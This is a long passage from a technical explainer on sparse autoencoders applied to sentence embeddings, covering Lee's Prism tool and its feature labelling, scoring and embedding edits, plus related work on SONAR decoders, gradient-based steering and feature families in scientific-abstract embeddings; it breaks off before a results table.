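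To train the autoencoders, Lee split MiniPile, a medium-sized collection of English text, into about 31 million sentences and computed an embedding for each. MiniPile includes computer code and other text unlike that in an encyclopedia. Lee warns that Contra may handle technical and conversational text less well, so some of these embeddings may represent their sentences poorly.

The autoencoders were the older type, which uses an L1 penalty. Lee tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as wide as the embedding, but got good results only at 8 times. At that ratio, the autoencoder for the smallest Contra model has 4,096 features and the one for the largest has 16,384.

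A strong penalty from the start of training killed too many features. Feature directions are close to random at first, so an active feature does little to improve the reconstruction but still adds to the penalty, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to switch it off. Lee therefore raised λ, the penalty's weight, gradually from zero to its full value over the first quarter of training. He later added a method from Anthropic that gives dead features a separate training signal, and saw a clear improvement.

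Lee trained each autoencoder on all the sentences twice, in batches of 512 to 1,024, for roughly 60,000 to 120,000 updates. He thought it essential to keep training after the loss stopped falling, but he later doubted that repeating the data had helped and recommended collecting more. Anthropic trained its 2023 autoencoders on about 8 billion vectors without repeating any.

### The second bump

Apart from its loss and sparsity, the most reliable sign of a good autoencoder was the shape of its histogram of feature densities. A feature's density is the share of training sentences on which it is active, and the histogram shows the natural logarithm of this density for all features. A feature active on 310 of the 31 million sentences has a density of 0.00001 and appears at −11.5, while one active on 31,000 appears at −6.9.

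In a good run, the histogram had a tall spike on the left and a smaller bump to its right. The spike contained dead and extremely rare features, which did not seem to have clear meanings. The interpretable features were in the bump. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same two groups in their autoencoders and suspected that the very rare features were a by-product of training.

This test does not work for every kind of autoencoder. Gao and colleagues saw only one peak in their top-k autoencoders, where the logarithms of the densities roughly followed a bell curve. The lack of a second peak in these autoencoders is not evidence that their features are bad.

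### The labelling prompt

GPT-4 wrote the labels. For each feature, it received up to 50 of the sentences that activated the feature most strongly and a set of sentences that did not activate it. Each set was limited to 3,000 tokens. GPT-4 was prompted to find the most specific attribute that all the activating sentences shared and none of the others had. It first wrote out its reasoning, then described the attribute in full, and finally gave a label of 4 to 8 words.

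Unlike OpenAI's prompt, Prism's had no token activations to show which words mattered, so GPT-4 had to infer what the active sentences had in common. The inactive sentences helped rule out properties that nearly all text shares.

The prompt has no option for features without a pattern, so GPT-4 labels every feature. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, the prompt lets GPT-4o-mini answer "Unlabelable" if the ten sentences that activate a feature most strongly have no clear pattern. Prism relies on the score to identify such features.

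### Normalised aggregate scoring

When a feature had no obvious meaning, GPT-4 tended to give it a label such as "Coherent, factual English sentences". Lee designed normalised aggregate scoring to filter these out. GPT-4 reads a list of sentences and the description of the attribute, and estimates what percentage of the sentences fit. It does this for the active sentences and for the inactive ones, and the score is the difference:

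score = share of active sentences that fit − share of inactive sentences that fit

Suppose a feature responds to sentences about railways. With invented numbers, four possible descriptions might score as follows:

| Description | Active sentences that fit | Inactive sentences that fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent English sentences | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Steam railways | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
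| Railways | 94% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Transport | 100% | 3% | 0.97 |

The first description fits almost every active sentence, but its score is close to zero because it fits almost every other sentence too. Like detection with random excerpts, the method penalises overly broad labels too little. "Transport" scores higher than the correct description because it also fits a few active sentences that mention railways only indirectly, while all the other sentences about transport lower its score by just 0.03. If the feature is active on one sentence in 10,000 and 3% of all sentences concern transport, about 300 sentences fit the description for every one that activates the feature.

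A simple formula links the score to EleutherAI's detection score. If GPT-4's percentages are the same as it would get by judging the sentences one at a time, and a detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive sentences, then

score = 2 × detection accuracy − 1

Guessing therefore scores 0 instead of 0.5, and a Prism score of 0.8 corresponds to 90% accuracy. The two scores are still not directly comparable, because EleutherAI tested labels on weak activations as well as strong ones. Prism's version is cheaper because GPT-4 returns only two numbers per feature, but nobody can see which sentences GPT-4 counted or whether it counted them correctly.

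Wang and colleagues use a related score, based on four active and four inactive texts per feature. If a is the share of active texts that fit the label and b is the share of inactive texts that do not, the score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). A label that fits every text scores 0 under both this formula and Lee's. But a label that fits half of the active texts and half of the inactive ones, which has no predictive value, scores 0.5 under this formula and 0 under Lee's.

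Lee found that the score agreed with his own judgement of the labels, though he gives no figures for the agreement. For each training run he counted the features that scored above thresholds such as 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, and he could use these counts to choose training settings without reading the labels. This let him, working alone, try far more settings than he otherwise could have. He acknowledges that the method is less rigorous than OpenAI's simulation. Choosing settings by this score also makes it weaker evidence for the quality of the resulting features.

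Lee does not report scoring the labels on sentences that were new to GPT-4. Prism's data format has one list of active sentences and one of inactive sentences per feature, which suggests that the same sentences may have been used to write and score each label. A label could then score well by describing something that only the sampled sentences share. If a feature responds to formal prose but its 50 strongest sentences happen to come from court rulings, a label about courts would get a high score. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this by scoring labels on separate examples.

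A smaller problem is that GPT-4 scores the full description of the attribute, not the short label that a user sees in Prism.

### The kinds of feature

The features cover both the content of a sentence and its form. Lee's examples include:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Topic | Railways, cell biology, baking, farming, law |
| Tone | High intensity or emotionality |
| Wording | Sentences starting with "L" or "Despite", "not… but…" |
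| Punctuation and grammar | Bulleted list items, strings of adjectives, "can" or "could" |
| Numbers | The number two, the numbers 12 or 13, ordered sequences |
| Languages and code | French, JavaScript, web addresses |

When Lee entered a paragraph about Taylor Swift, the active features included lists, dates and female pronouns. He also used the features to highlight sentences on the first page or so of the novel *Neuromancer*. One feature was active on dialogue, another on first-person narration, and a third only where the text contained "not".

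Some labels are imprecise. One feature was labelled "Starts with special character", but its sentences all began with a hyphen and a space, like items in a bulleted list. The feature for high emotional intensity was among the strongest on a plain sentence about which features "activate strongly" for a given text. The word "strongly" may have been enough to activate it, even though the sentence isn't emotional.

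Lee chose these examples by hand and warns against treating them as typical. The features that ranked highest on score and density combined reliably had obvious meanings. He published a map of every feature with a score above 0.8 but does not say what share of all features that is, so the map shows the variety of the features but not how often the method succeeds.

Contra is also an unusual embedding model. It has to preserve wording and punctuation to rebuild the text, so its features would naturally include them. Lee expected the method to work on any reasonably good embedding model, partly because he had mapped Contra's embedding space to that of a commercial OpenAI model, but he had not tested this. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* provides some support. It applies a top-k autoencoder to E5, a widely used model for search, and reports features for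 quotations, the phrase "there is" and the number 21, so features for small details of wording also occur in a model that doesn't have to reproduce the text.

### Finer features in larger models

Lee found that larger Contra models had more interpretable features and more specific ones. His main example is Christianity. The number of features in each row follows from the embedding size, since each dictionary is eight times as wide:

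| Contra model | Embedding size | Features | Some features about Christianity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million parameters) | 512 | 4,096 | Christian themes in general; institutions such as the Catholic Church |
| Base (220 million) | 768 | 6,144 | Mentions of God; sin and salvation |
| Large (770 million) | 1,024 | 8,192 | Bible verses; salvation and resurrection |
| XL (3 billion) | 2,048 | 16,384 | Apocalyptic themes; interpreting verses; verses with numbers; verses without numbers |

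The larger models also had more features for particular words and phrases. This could be because the models represent finer distinctions, because their autoencoders have more features, or both. The XL autoencoder has four times as many features as the small one, and larger autoencoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones even when the embedding model stays the same. A fair test would give the small model 16,384 features too, which is 32 times its embedding size. Lee tried that ratio but could not get good results with the settings he had time to explore, so the example does not establish how much of the extra detail comes from the embedding model.

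### Labels based only on the strongest activations

Lee's last caveat is that the labels describe only a feature's strongest activations. The 50 sentences shown to GPT-4 are about a sixth of the total for a feature active on 310 sentences, but only 0.16% for one active on 31,000, where the rest may have little to do with the label.

Lee refers here to the "interpretability illusion", which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* after finding it in sentence embeddings from the language model BERT. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten that scored highest on a given coordinate of the embedding. For one coordinate, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described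 people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each coordinate they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

They also tested random directions in the embedding space. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to similar sentences lying close together in the embedding space. The sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning.

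The result matters for Prism because normalised aggregate scoring could not detect the problem. The top sentences of a random direction would also share some property that most other sentences lack, so an accurate description of them would score well. Prism's features have one advantage over BERT's coordinates. They are inactive on most sentences, so the strongest examples of a rare feature make up more of what it responds to. Lee does not report a comparison with random directions labelled and scored in the same way, which would have shown how much of a typical score comes from the features themselves.

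## Prism: rewriting a sentence by editing its embedding

Prism also lets a user change a feature of a sentence and read the resulting sentence. Lee's main example is a two-sentence passage about his own research that ends with "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". When he raised the feature "Nautical terms and situations", the passage became one about ships and crews. Raising "Sweet Treats and Baking" produced text about ice cream and "delicious smoothies". Raising a feature for French produced broken but recognisable French, although Contra's training text was mostly English. Raising the nautical, baking and history features together produced text that mentioned shipwrecks, cake decorations and vanilla.

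Lee says that editing embeddings is not yet competitive with prompting a larger model to rewrite the text. He values the edits partly as evidence about the features. If raising a feature makes a text nautical, the feature's direction may represent that property rather than merely correlate with it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the new text comes from the edit rather than from the decoder that writes it.

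### Turning an embedding back into text

Contra is a text autoencoder, a model that converts text to an embedding and back. Prism edits a sentence by changing its embedding using the sparse autoencoder, then passing the result to Contra's decoder. Edits to search queries or inside chat models do not need Contra's decoder, because the search engine or chat model uses the edited vector directly.

The decoder generates one token at a time, using the embedding and the tokens so far but not the original text. If the embedding has lost a detail, the decoder can only substitute something plausible. In Lee's samples, the decoder reproduced the sentence about the quick brown fox exactly, but in a description of Notion it changed "run an entire company" to "do your own writing".

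Later work mostly uses a larger text autoencoder from Meta, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, trained on 200 languages. It averages the encoder's token vectors into a single embedding of 1,024 numbers. They compared several training objectives:

| Training objective | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Errors in matching translations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
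| SONAR | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with further decoder training | 41.7 | 15.2% |

BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over all 200 languages. The last column shows how often a search by embedding fails to find a sentence's English translation among similar sentences.

Training on plain copying gives almost perfect reconstructions, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers can hold nearly all the wording of a sentence. But the embeddings become much worse for comparing meanings, because translations no longer lie close together. Duquenne and colleagues therefore gave copying very little weight in training, and the SONAR decoder often paraphrases. In their English example, "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages".

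The average over 200 languages understates how well SONAR handles English. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used SONAR to reconstruct 790 short English queries, with a BLEU score equivalent to 72. SONAR also seems more reliable than Contra on technical text. In an informal comparison, SONAR reproduced a paragraph about three text autoencoders almost word for word, while Contra changed the models' names to "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded" and the number 1024 to 1025.

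SONAR's successor decodes better still. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested translation into English through a single embedding. The score for overlapping characters and words rose from 52.9 to 55.4 on the 200 languages, and from 18.7 to 41.3 on Bible texts in 1,560 languages, most of which SONAR had not covered. The team points out that such scores depend on the decoder's size and training as well as on the embeddings.

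Decoders this good make edits possible without a custom model like Contra. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) uses SONAR to encode texts and decode their simplified versions. In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on SONAR embeddings. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 64 are active for each embedding. That is 128 features per embedding dimension, compared with eight in Prism.

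### Noise, and corrections by the decoder

Since an edited embedding may not match any real text, the decoder has to cope with unfamiliar input. In informal tests of SONAR, the decoded text began to break down when random noise was more than about half as long as the embedding, or when the cosine similarity between the noisy and original embeddings fell below about 0.9. These two limits agree with each other. In a space with many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given vector, so noise of relative length 0.5 gives a cosine of

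1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

The limit varied a lot from text to text.

Lee's edits appear to go much further. He used strengths between 1 and 2 on embeddings of length 1. If the feature directions also have length 1, as is usual, an edit of strength 2 at right angles to the embedding produces a new embedding whose cosine similarity to the original is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Random noise of that size would ruin a SONAR embedding. Contra still produced readable sentences on the requested topic, which suggests that the feature directions are far from random. But Contra may also tolerate more noise than SONAR, and Lee does not show what a random direction of the same length would do.

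Readable output is only weak evidence that an edited embedding is normal, because the decoder can correct for an abnormal one. *investigating representations in the embedding in sonar text* reports small embedding-editing experiments. Adding the difference between the embeddings of a string containing "cat" and one containing "dog" turned "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". With a more specific difference vector, only the second "dog" changed. But an attempt to replace "bit" with "apple" gave "dog a likes dog b". The decoder chose another verb, apparently because a noun would have made the sentence ungrammatical.

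Other changes to the embedding had no visible effect. The embeddings of English sentences and their Spanish translations differed by a nearly constant vector. Adding this vector to an English embedding made it almost identical to the Spanish one, yet the decoded text stayed the same.

An edit can also change properties that its label does not cover. Zinkovich and colleagues found one coordinate of the SONAR embedding that falls almost linearly as a query gets longer, with a correlation of −0.96. For randomly chosen coordinates, the absolute correlation with length averaged 0.20. An edit meant to make a sentence more nautical could also change its length if the feature direction includes this coordinate.

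### Addition and SAE intervention

Lee wanted edits that express the chosen feature strongly but leave other features alone. These aims conflict when feature directions overlap. His example is mentions of the US government and discussion of economics, which often occur together. If the embedding model gives these two features similar directions, a strong push towards one also moves the embedding towards the other.

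He tried three methods. Addition adds a multiple of the feature direction to the embedding. SAE intervention computes the activations, sets the chosen one to a new value, decodes the activations into an embedding and adds back the reconstruction error. Feature gradients begins with addition and then adjusts the embedding by gradient descent until its activations match a set of target values. The results for the nautical feature include these phrases:

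| Method | Phrases in the new text |
|---|---|
| Original passage | "creative work"; "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
| Addition | "shipboard knowledge"; "navigate faster and more dreamily" |
| SAE intervention | "navigating under sail"; "more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | "maritime exploration"; "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

Lee judged that addition expressed the theme strongly but lost much of the original phrasing, that SAE intervention kept more of it, and that feature gradients kept the most.

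The algebra casts doubt on the difference between addition and SAE intervention. Let d be the direction of the chosen feature, z its current activation and z′ the new one. Addition of strength α gives

x′ = x + αd

SAE intervention uses the error-preserving formula x + D(z′ − z), in which z and z′ are full lists of activations. Only one activation changes, so every other term is zero, and what remains is

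x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

Both methods therefore move the embedding along the same line and differ only in how far they move it. If the feature starts at 0.5, addition of strength 2 moves the embedding by 2, while SAE intervention with a target of 2 moves it by 1.5. If the feature starts at zero, the two methods give the same embedding.

Lee expected SAE intervention to be cleaner because the sparse autoencoder has learned to undo some of the interference between features. That may make the activations more accurate, but the edit uses only one activation, to set the length of the step. The edit does not remove any overlap between d and other feature directions.

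### Other explanations for the different outputs

The original passage has nothing to do with ships, so its nautical activation was probably at or near zero. Addition and SAE intervention should then have given nearly the same embedding for the same target, yet the texts Lee shows are clearly different.

One possible reason is random sampling. The example code that Lee published for Contra picks each token at random from the most probable ones, which together make up 90% of the probability, so the same embedding can give a different sentence on every run. Lee's list of examples contains another nautical version of the same passage, at strength 2, which matches none of the three in the comparison. Always choosing the most probable token would remove this source of variation.

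The methods may also have used different edit strengths, which Lee does not list for each output. Strength affects the wording even when features do not overlap, because Contra rescales every embedding to length 1 before decoding. If d has length 1 and is at right angles to the embedding, the original content is at 71% of its former size after an edit of strength 1 and rescaling, and at 45% after an edit of strength 2. A weaker edit would therefore keep more of the original phrasing with either method.

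Some changes probably come from the decoder alone. The passage uses "I", but the nautical versions use "her" or "she", as does the version made by raising a feature for randomness. Neither feature concerns pronouns. Contra was trained on Wikipedia articles, which seldom use the first person, so its decoder may tend to replace "I" regardless of the edit.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls that would separate these explanations. Decoding the unedited passage (a null edit) would show how much the wording changes anyway. Edits of the same size in other directions would show what any edit of that size does, and measuring other properties would reveal side effects. Lee presents his comparison as a set of chosen examples and reports none of these controls.

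### How feature gradients deals with overlap

Feature gradients can change both the direction and the length of an edit. Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Suppose also that the encoder computes each feature's value as a dot product with no offset, and that both values start at zero.

Adding one unit of A gives a reading of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, although nobody asked for B. To get a reading of 1 for A and 0 for B, one needs amounts a and b such that

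a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0

The solution is a = 4/3 and b = −2/3, so the edit has to add more of A than before and subtract some of B.

Gradient descent finds these amounts step by step. The table shows plain gradient descent on the sum of the squared errors, with a step size of 0.5:

| Step | Change to the embedding | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (addition) | A | 1 | 0.5 |
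| 1 | A − 0.5B | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25A − 0.5B | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.25A − 0.625B | 0.94 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.33A − 0.67B | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting B removes the unwanted reading but also lowers A, so the next step adds more of A. These adjustments repeat until both readings are right.

In a real sparse autoencoder, gradient descent has to start from the result of addition. If the nautical activation is zero because ReLU has cut off a negative number, a tiny change to the embedding leaves it at zero, so its gradient is also zero. All the other activations already have their target values, so gradient descent from the unedited embedding would never move. Addition avoids this by switching the feature on first.

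The correction gets larger as the overlap between A and B grows. If their cosine is c, the edit adds 1/(1 − c²) of A and −c/(1 − c²) of B, and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). With c = 0.5, the length is 1.15. With c = 0.9, the edit adds 5.3 units of A and −4.7 of B, and its length is 2.3. A precise edit can therefore move the embedding further from the original than a crude one.

Subtracting B may also be unnecessary. Real encoders have offsets that filter out weak readings, and an offset of −0.5 on B would reduce its reading to zero after plain addition. The subtraction would then remove something the encoder had not detected.

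Whether the user wants B removed depends on the edit. Lee did not compare the methods systematically, but after hundreds of edits he found addition most effective for broad features such as topic, voice and style, and feature gradients most effective for precise changes such as adding a particular word or number. He suggests that a broad topic *should* bring related features with it. A passage about ships will normally also mention sailors and the sea, and suppressing these would make it less natural. When the edit adds the number two, related features are more likely to be mistakes.

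### The target in the published code

Lee describes the target of feature gradients as the activations the user wants, but his published code can be read as using a different target. The function receives the original embedding, the requested edit and a tensor (an array of numbers) named `original_features`. It uses the requested edit only for the initial addition, then runs 500 steps to make the activations match `original_features`.

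If the calling program has already put the new nautical value into that tensor, the code does what Lee describes. If the tensor still holds the activations of the unedited passage, gradient descent undoes the edit. In the example with A and B, the target would be zero for both features, so the procedure would remove A along with B.

The 500 steps are enough to do this. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The rate starts at 0.001 and falls to zero, so each coordinate can move by about 0.25 over the 500 steps. An edit of length 2 in a 1,024-dimensional space changes a typical coordinate by only 0.06.

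With a real encoder, the edit would probably not disappear completely. Once the nautical activation fell to zero, its gradient would too, so any part of the edit too weak to activate the feature could remain. The result might be a faintly nautical text very close to the original, which a reader could mistake for an unusually precise edit. Lee's output is strongly nautical, so he probably set the target value first, but we can't confirm this from the function alone. Anyone who reuses the function should change the tensor before calling it.

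The function also copies the original embedding but never uses the copy. Only the activations tie the new embedding to the original, so the reconstruction error can change during gradient descent, whereas SAE intervention keeps it fixed.

### Controlled tests of gradient-based editing

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compared a related method with several alternatives. They edited query activations inside small chat models instead of sentence embeddings. A token's query is a vector that determines which parts of the preceding text the token draws on. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained a separate sparse autoencoder for the queries of each attention head in one middle layer.

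Their target is also different from Lee's. It is a prototype, the average list of activations over examples of a desired behaviour, and not a new value for one labelled feature. If dⱼ is the squared distance from the current activations z to the prototype cⱼ, the score for the target T is

P(T) = exp(−d_T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

Gradient steps change z to raise this score, and the decoder then converts z back into queries. Unlike Lee's SAE intervention, this last step discards the reconstruction error, which may affect the results.

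In the first task, the model received a text description of a grid with walls and had to write a path from start to goal. The target was a short path, a safe path that touches few walls, or a long path. A program checked whether each path was valid and met the target. The second task was feedback on C++ code at one of six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills from "remember" to "create", with GPT-4o judging the level. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Qwen3-4B for the paths and Phi-3-Mini for the feedback:

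| Method | Short | Safe | Long | Feedback level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | – |
| Fixed vector added to the model's main token vectors | 53.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Fixed vectors added to attention heads | 32.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Fixed direction in the sparse activations | 54.8 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 17.1 |
| Gradient steps without a sparse autoencoder | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 21.1 |
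| Gradient steps on the sparse activations | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 25.4 |

The comparison closest to Lee's question is between a fixed direction and gradient steps in the same sparse activations. For the paths, gradient steps did better by a point or less on Qwen and by at most 3.1 points on the other two models, but the advantage appeared for all three models and all three targets. For the feedback, the advantage was 8.3 points, though even the best result is modest given that guessing among six levels would give 16.7%.

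On Qwen, gradient steps preserved the rest of the task better than adding a fixed vector to the main token vectors, but on Phi and Llama they did worse. About 21% of the paths on Qwen broke the rules of the grid with gradient steps, compared with 39% of the short and safe paths with the fixed vector. For safe paths on Phi, the rates were 52% with gradient steps and 39% with the fixed vector.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried a penalty for moving far from the original activations, which Lee's code lacks. The penalty made little difference to the paths, but in the feedback task average success fell from 25.4% to 18.3%, and most of the output stayed at "evaluate", the level Phi tended to produce anyway. Staying close to the original stopped the edit from reaching its target, which is the same conflict between strength and precision that Lee describes.

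A further test supports the use of sparse activations. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas replaced the autoencoder's L1 penalty with a penalty on squared activations, which does not produce sparsity. The same gradient procedure then shifted the distances to the other prototypes by up to 4.9 times as much as it had with the L1 penalty.

The last test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and applied gradient steps directly to the queries without a sparse autoencoder. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On Qwen, it was 0.675 without an edit, 0.708 with a fixed vector added to the queries, and 0.741 with the gradient steps. On Llama, the corresponding scores were 0.737, 0.787 and 0.793. The gradient steps changed the models' next-token probabilities about a thirteenth as much as the fixed vector did on Qwen, and about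 a sixtieth as much on Llama.

The formula for the score suggests where this advantage comes from. The gradient of log P(T) is

2(c_T − Σⱼ P(j)cⱼ)

With only two prototypes, such as truthful and untruthful, this becomes 2(1 − P(T)) times the difference between them. The direction is then the same for every text, as with a fixed vector, but the step gets shorter as the activations approach the target. If the TruthfulQA test used two such classes, its gradient method differed from a fixed vector along the same line in that the length of the step depended on the starting point. SAE intervention differs from addition in the same way.

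## Features of scientific abstracts and how they are organised

O'Neill and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into 1,536 numbers. This is a commercial embedding model built for uses such as search, whereas Lee used his own research model for Prism. O'Neill's team used whole abstracts of scientific papers, 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning. They measured how the results depend on the autoencoder's size, then looked for groups of related features.

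### How the error falls with size

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate top-k autoencoders for the two fields, where k is the number of features active on each abstract. They trained each one for about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts, which is about 50 passes over the astrophysics abstracts and 88 over the machine-learning ones, compared with two passes in Prism. The table shows the error for astrophysics as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average embedding.

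| Features | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.226 | 0.182 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| 6,144 | 0.213 | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| 9,216 | 0.198 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| 12,288 | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.094 |

The figures for machine learning differ by no more than 0.01. For a fixed k, the error L follows a power law in the number of features n:

L(n) = c · n^(−α)

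The exponent α lies between 0.12 and 0.18, so the error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. At 0.12, halving the error would take about 320 times as many features. Doubling k lowers the error by 17% to 25%, more than the 6% to 12% from doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features.

The autoencoders with small k and n had the highest label scores, perhaps because they learn broader features that are easier to recognise, but they did not have the best reconstruction.

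### Scores from six abstracts

GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some random abstracts that did not activate it. Its instructions were to list the concepts that the active abstracts shared, remove any that also appeared in the inactive ones, and choose the simplest concept that fitted, in at most eight words. Mentioning Occam's razor in the prompt noticeably improved the results. Most labels name a topic, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background" or "Arithmetic operations in transformers". Others describe the kind of paper, such as "Critique or refutation of theories", and one feature responded to humorous writing.

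GPT-4o-mini, the scorer, then read six new abstracts one at a time, three that activated the feature and three that did not. For each abstract, it gave a confidence from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active). The score is the Pearson correlation between these confidences and the true labels, coded as −1 or +1. The median score was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics autoencoders and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine-learning ones.

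This test is stricter than Prism's in one respect. The three active abstracts are drawn at random from all those that activate the feature, so a label that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. The inactive abstracts come from the same field, so a label such as "astronomy" would get no credit.

The weakness of this test is that it uses so few abstracts. If the scorer always answers −1 or +1, the correlation is 1 with no mistakes, 0.71 with one mistake, and 0.33 with one false positive and one false negative. The median correlation for machine learning is therefore about what one wrong answer in six would give. The F1 score, which O'Neill and colleagues also computed, can take only eleven different values.

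A single feature's score therefore depends largely on luck. A label that lets the scorer judge 90% of abstracts correctly has a 53% chance of producing six correct answers out of six, and one that lets it judge only 75% correctly still has an 18% chance. The medians are more reliable because they cover thousands of features, but a user cannot tell a good label from a mediocre one by the score of a single feature.

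The score also depends on which model does the scoring. O'Neill and colleagues tried GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 as both labeller and scorer on 50 features. When GPT-3.5 was the scorer, labels from GPT-4o did about as well as labels from GPT-3.5, which suggests that predicting activations was harder than writing labels. GPT-3.5 also gave less extreme confidences, which lowered the correlation much more than the F1 score.

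*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, reports higher scores than autoencoders trained on token vectors achieve. This is plausible, since the topic of an abstract is easier to name than the role of a token. But the scores also come from different tests, and judging whole abstracts is easier than predicting activations token by token.

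### Tracing feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. To trace this, O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature in a larger autoencoder to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one, the feature whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They did this for their three main autoencoders.

Some features did not split. "O-type stars and their properties" appeared once in each autoencoder, with cosine similarities above 0.98. A feature for periodicity also appeared in all three, but the larger autoencoders added narrower, related features. One of these, for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of bright galactic nucleus), appeared only in the largest.

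The method always returns a nearest neighbour, even for a feature with no related feature in the smaller autoencoder. "Luminous Blue Variables", a kind of star, was the nearest neighbour of features for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe the universe, and for Lyman break galaxies. The link is probably their similar abbreviations, LBV, LTB and LBG. O'Neill and colleagues count the LTB and LBG features as new, not as products of splitting.

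They also checked whether splitting forms a clean tree. If it does, going from the smallest autoencoder to the largest should lead to the same features directly or through the middle one. The two routes agreed for features that recur almost unchanged, but for most others they shared 60% of their features or less. This may be partly because the three autoencoders differ in k as well as size. With k held at 16, more than 1,100 features recurred in all three sizes with cosines above 0.95, but the number fell sharply at higher k.

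Comparing the autoencoders from the two fields casts doubt on the labels. Most directions in the astrophysics autoencoders had no close match in the machine-learning ones. But ten pairs of features had nearly identical directions, with cosines above 0.95, even though their labels had little overlap in meaning. One direction was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astrophysics and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. It may represent something more general, such as parts within a larger structure, or just the prefix "sub". Each label is reasonable for its own collection, but neither describes what the direction represents in the embedding model. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem in BERT.

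### Building feature families

Feature splitting concerns autoencoders of different sizes. O'Neill and colleagues also looked for feature families within a single autoencoder. A family has a broad parent feature and several narrower child features that tend to be active with it. The algorithm for finding families uses only features whose labels score at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation.

It first counts the abstracts on which each pair of features is active together. If Aᵢₖ is 1 when feature i is active on abstract k and 0 otherwise, the count is

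Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Aⱼₖ

Common features co-occur often with almost every other feature, so the next step divides each co-occurrence count by fᵢ, the number of abstracts on which feature i is active, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Each pair gets two values because the two features have different frequencies.

In this example with invented numbers, the feature "transformers" is active on 4,000 abstracts, "machine translation" on 600, "vision transformers" on 500 and "image patches" on 100. The last column divides by the rarer feature's frequency, which gives the larger of the two values.

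| Pair | Abstracts with both active | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, vision transformers | 400 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformers, image patches | 60 | 0.60 |
| Transformers, image patches | 50 | 0.50 |
| Transformers, machine translation | 300 | 0.50 |
| Vision transformers, machine translation | 5 | 0.01 |

The algorithm removes links below 0.1, here the last one. From the rest it builds a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects the features without loops and has the highest total value. The first three rows form a loop, so the weakest of them, between "transformers" and "image patches", goes. Each remaining link then gets an arrow from the more common feature to the rarer one:

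- transformers → vision transformers → image patches
- transformers → machine translation

A family consists of everything reachable from a feature with no incoming arrow, in this case all four features. The algorithm then removes the parents and starts again, so "vision transformers" can become the parent of a smaller family. After three rounds, it discards near-duplicate families, defined as those that share more than 60% of their combined members.

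This procedure arranges any set of linked features into a tree that runs from common to rare. The tree shape is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the embeddings, and the feature families need to be tested another way.

### How well the families hold together

O'Neill and colleagues expected each family to form a block in the table of co-activations. Features in the same family should be active together much more often than features in different families. Within a block, the children should be active with their parent but seldom with one another. GPT-4o also wrote a label for each family from the labels of its members, and predicted which abstracts would activate the family. The results, mostly medians, were:

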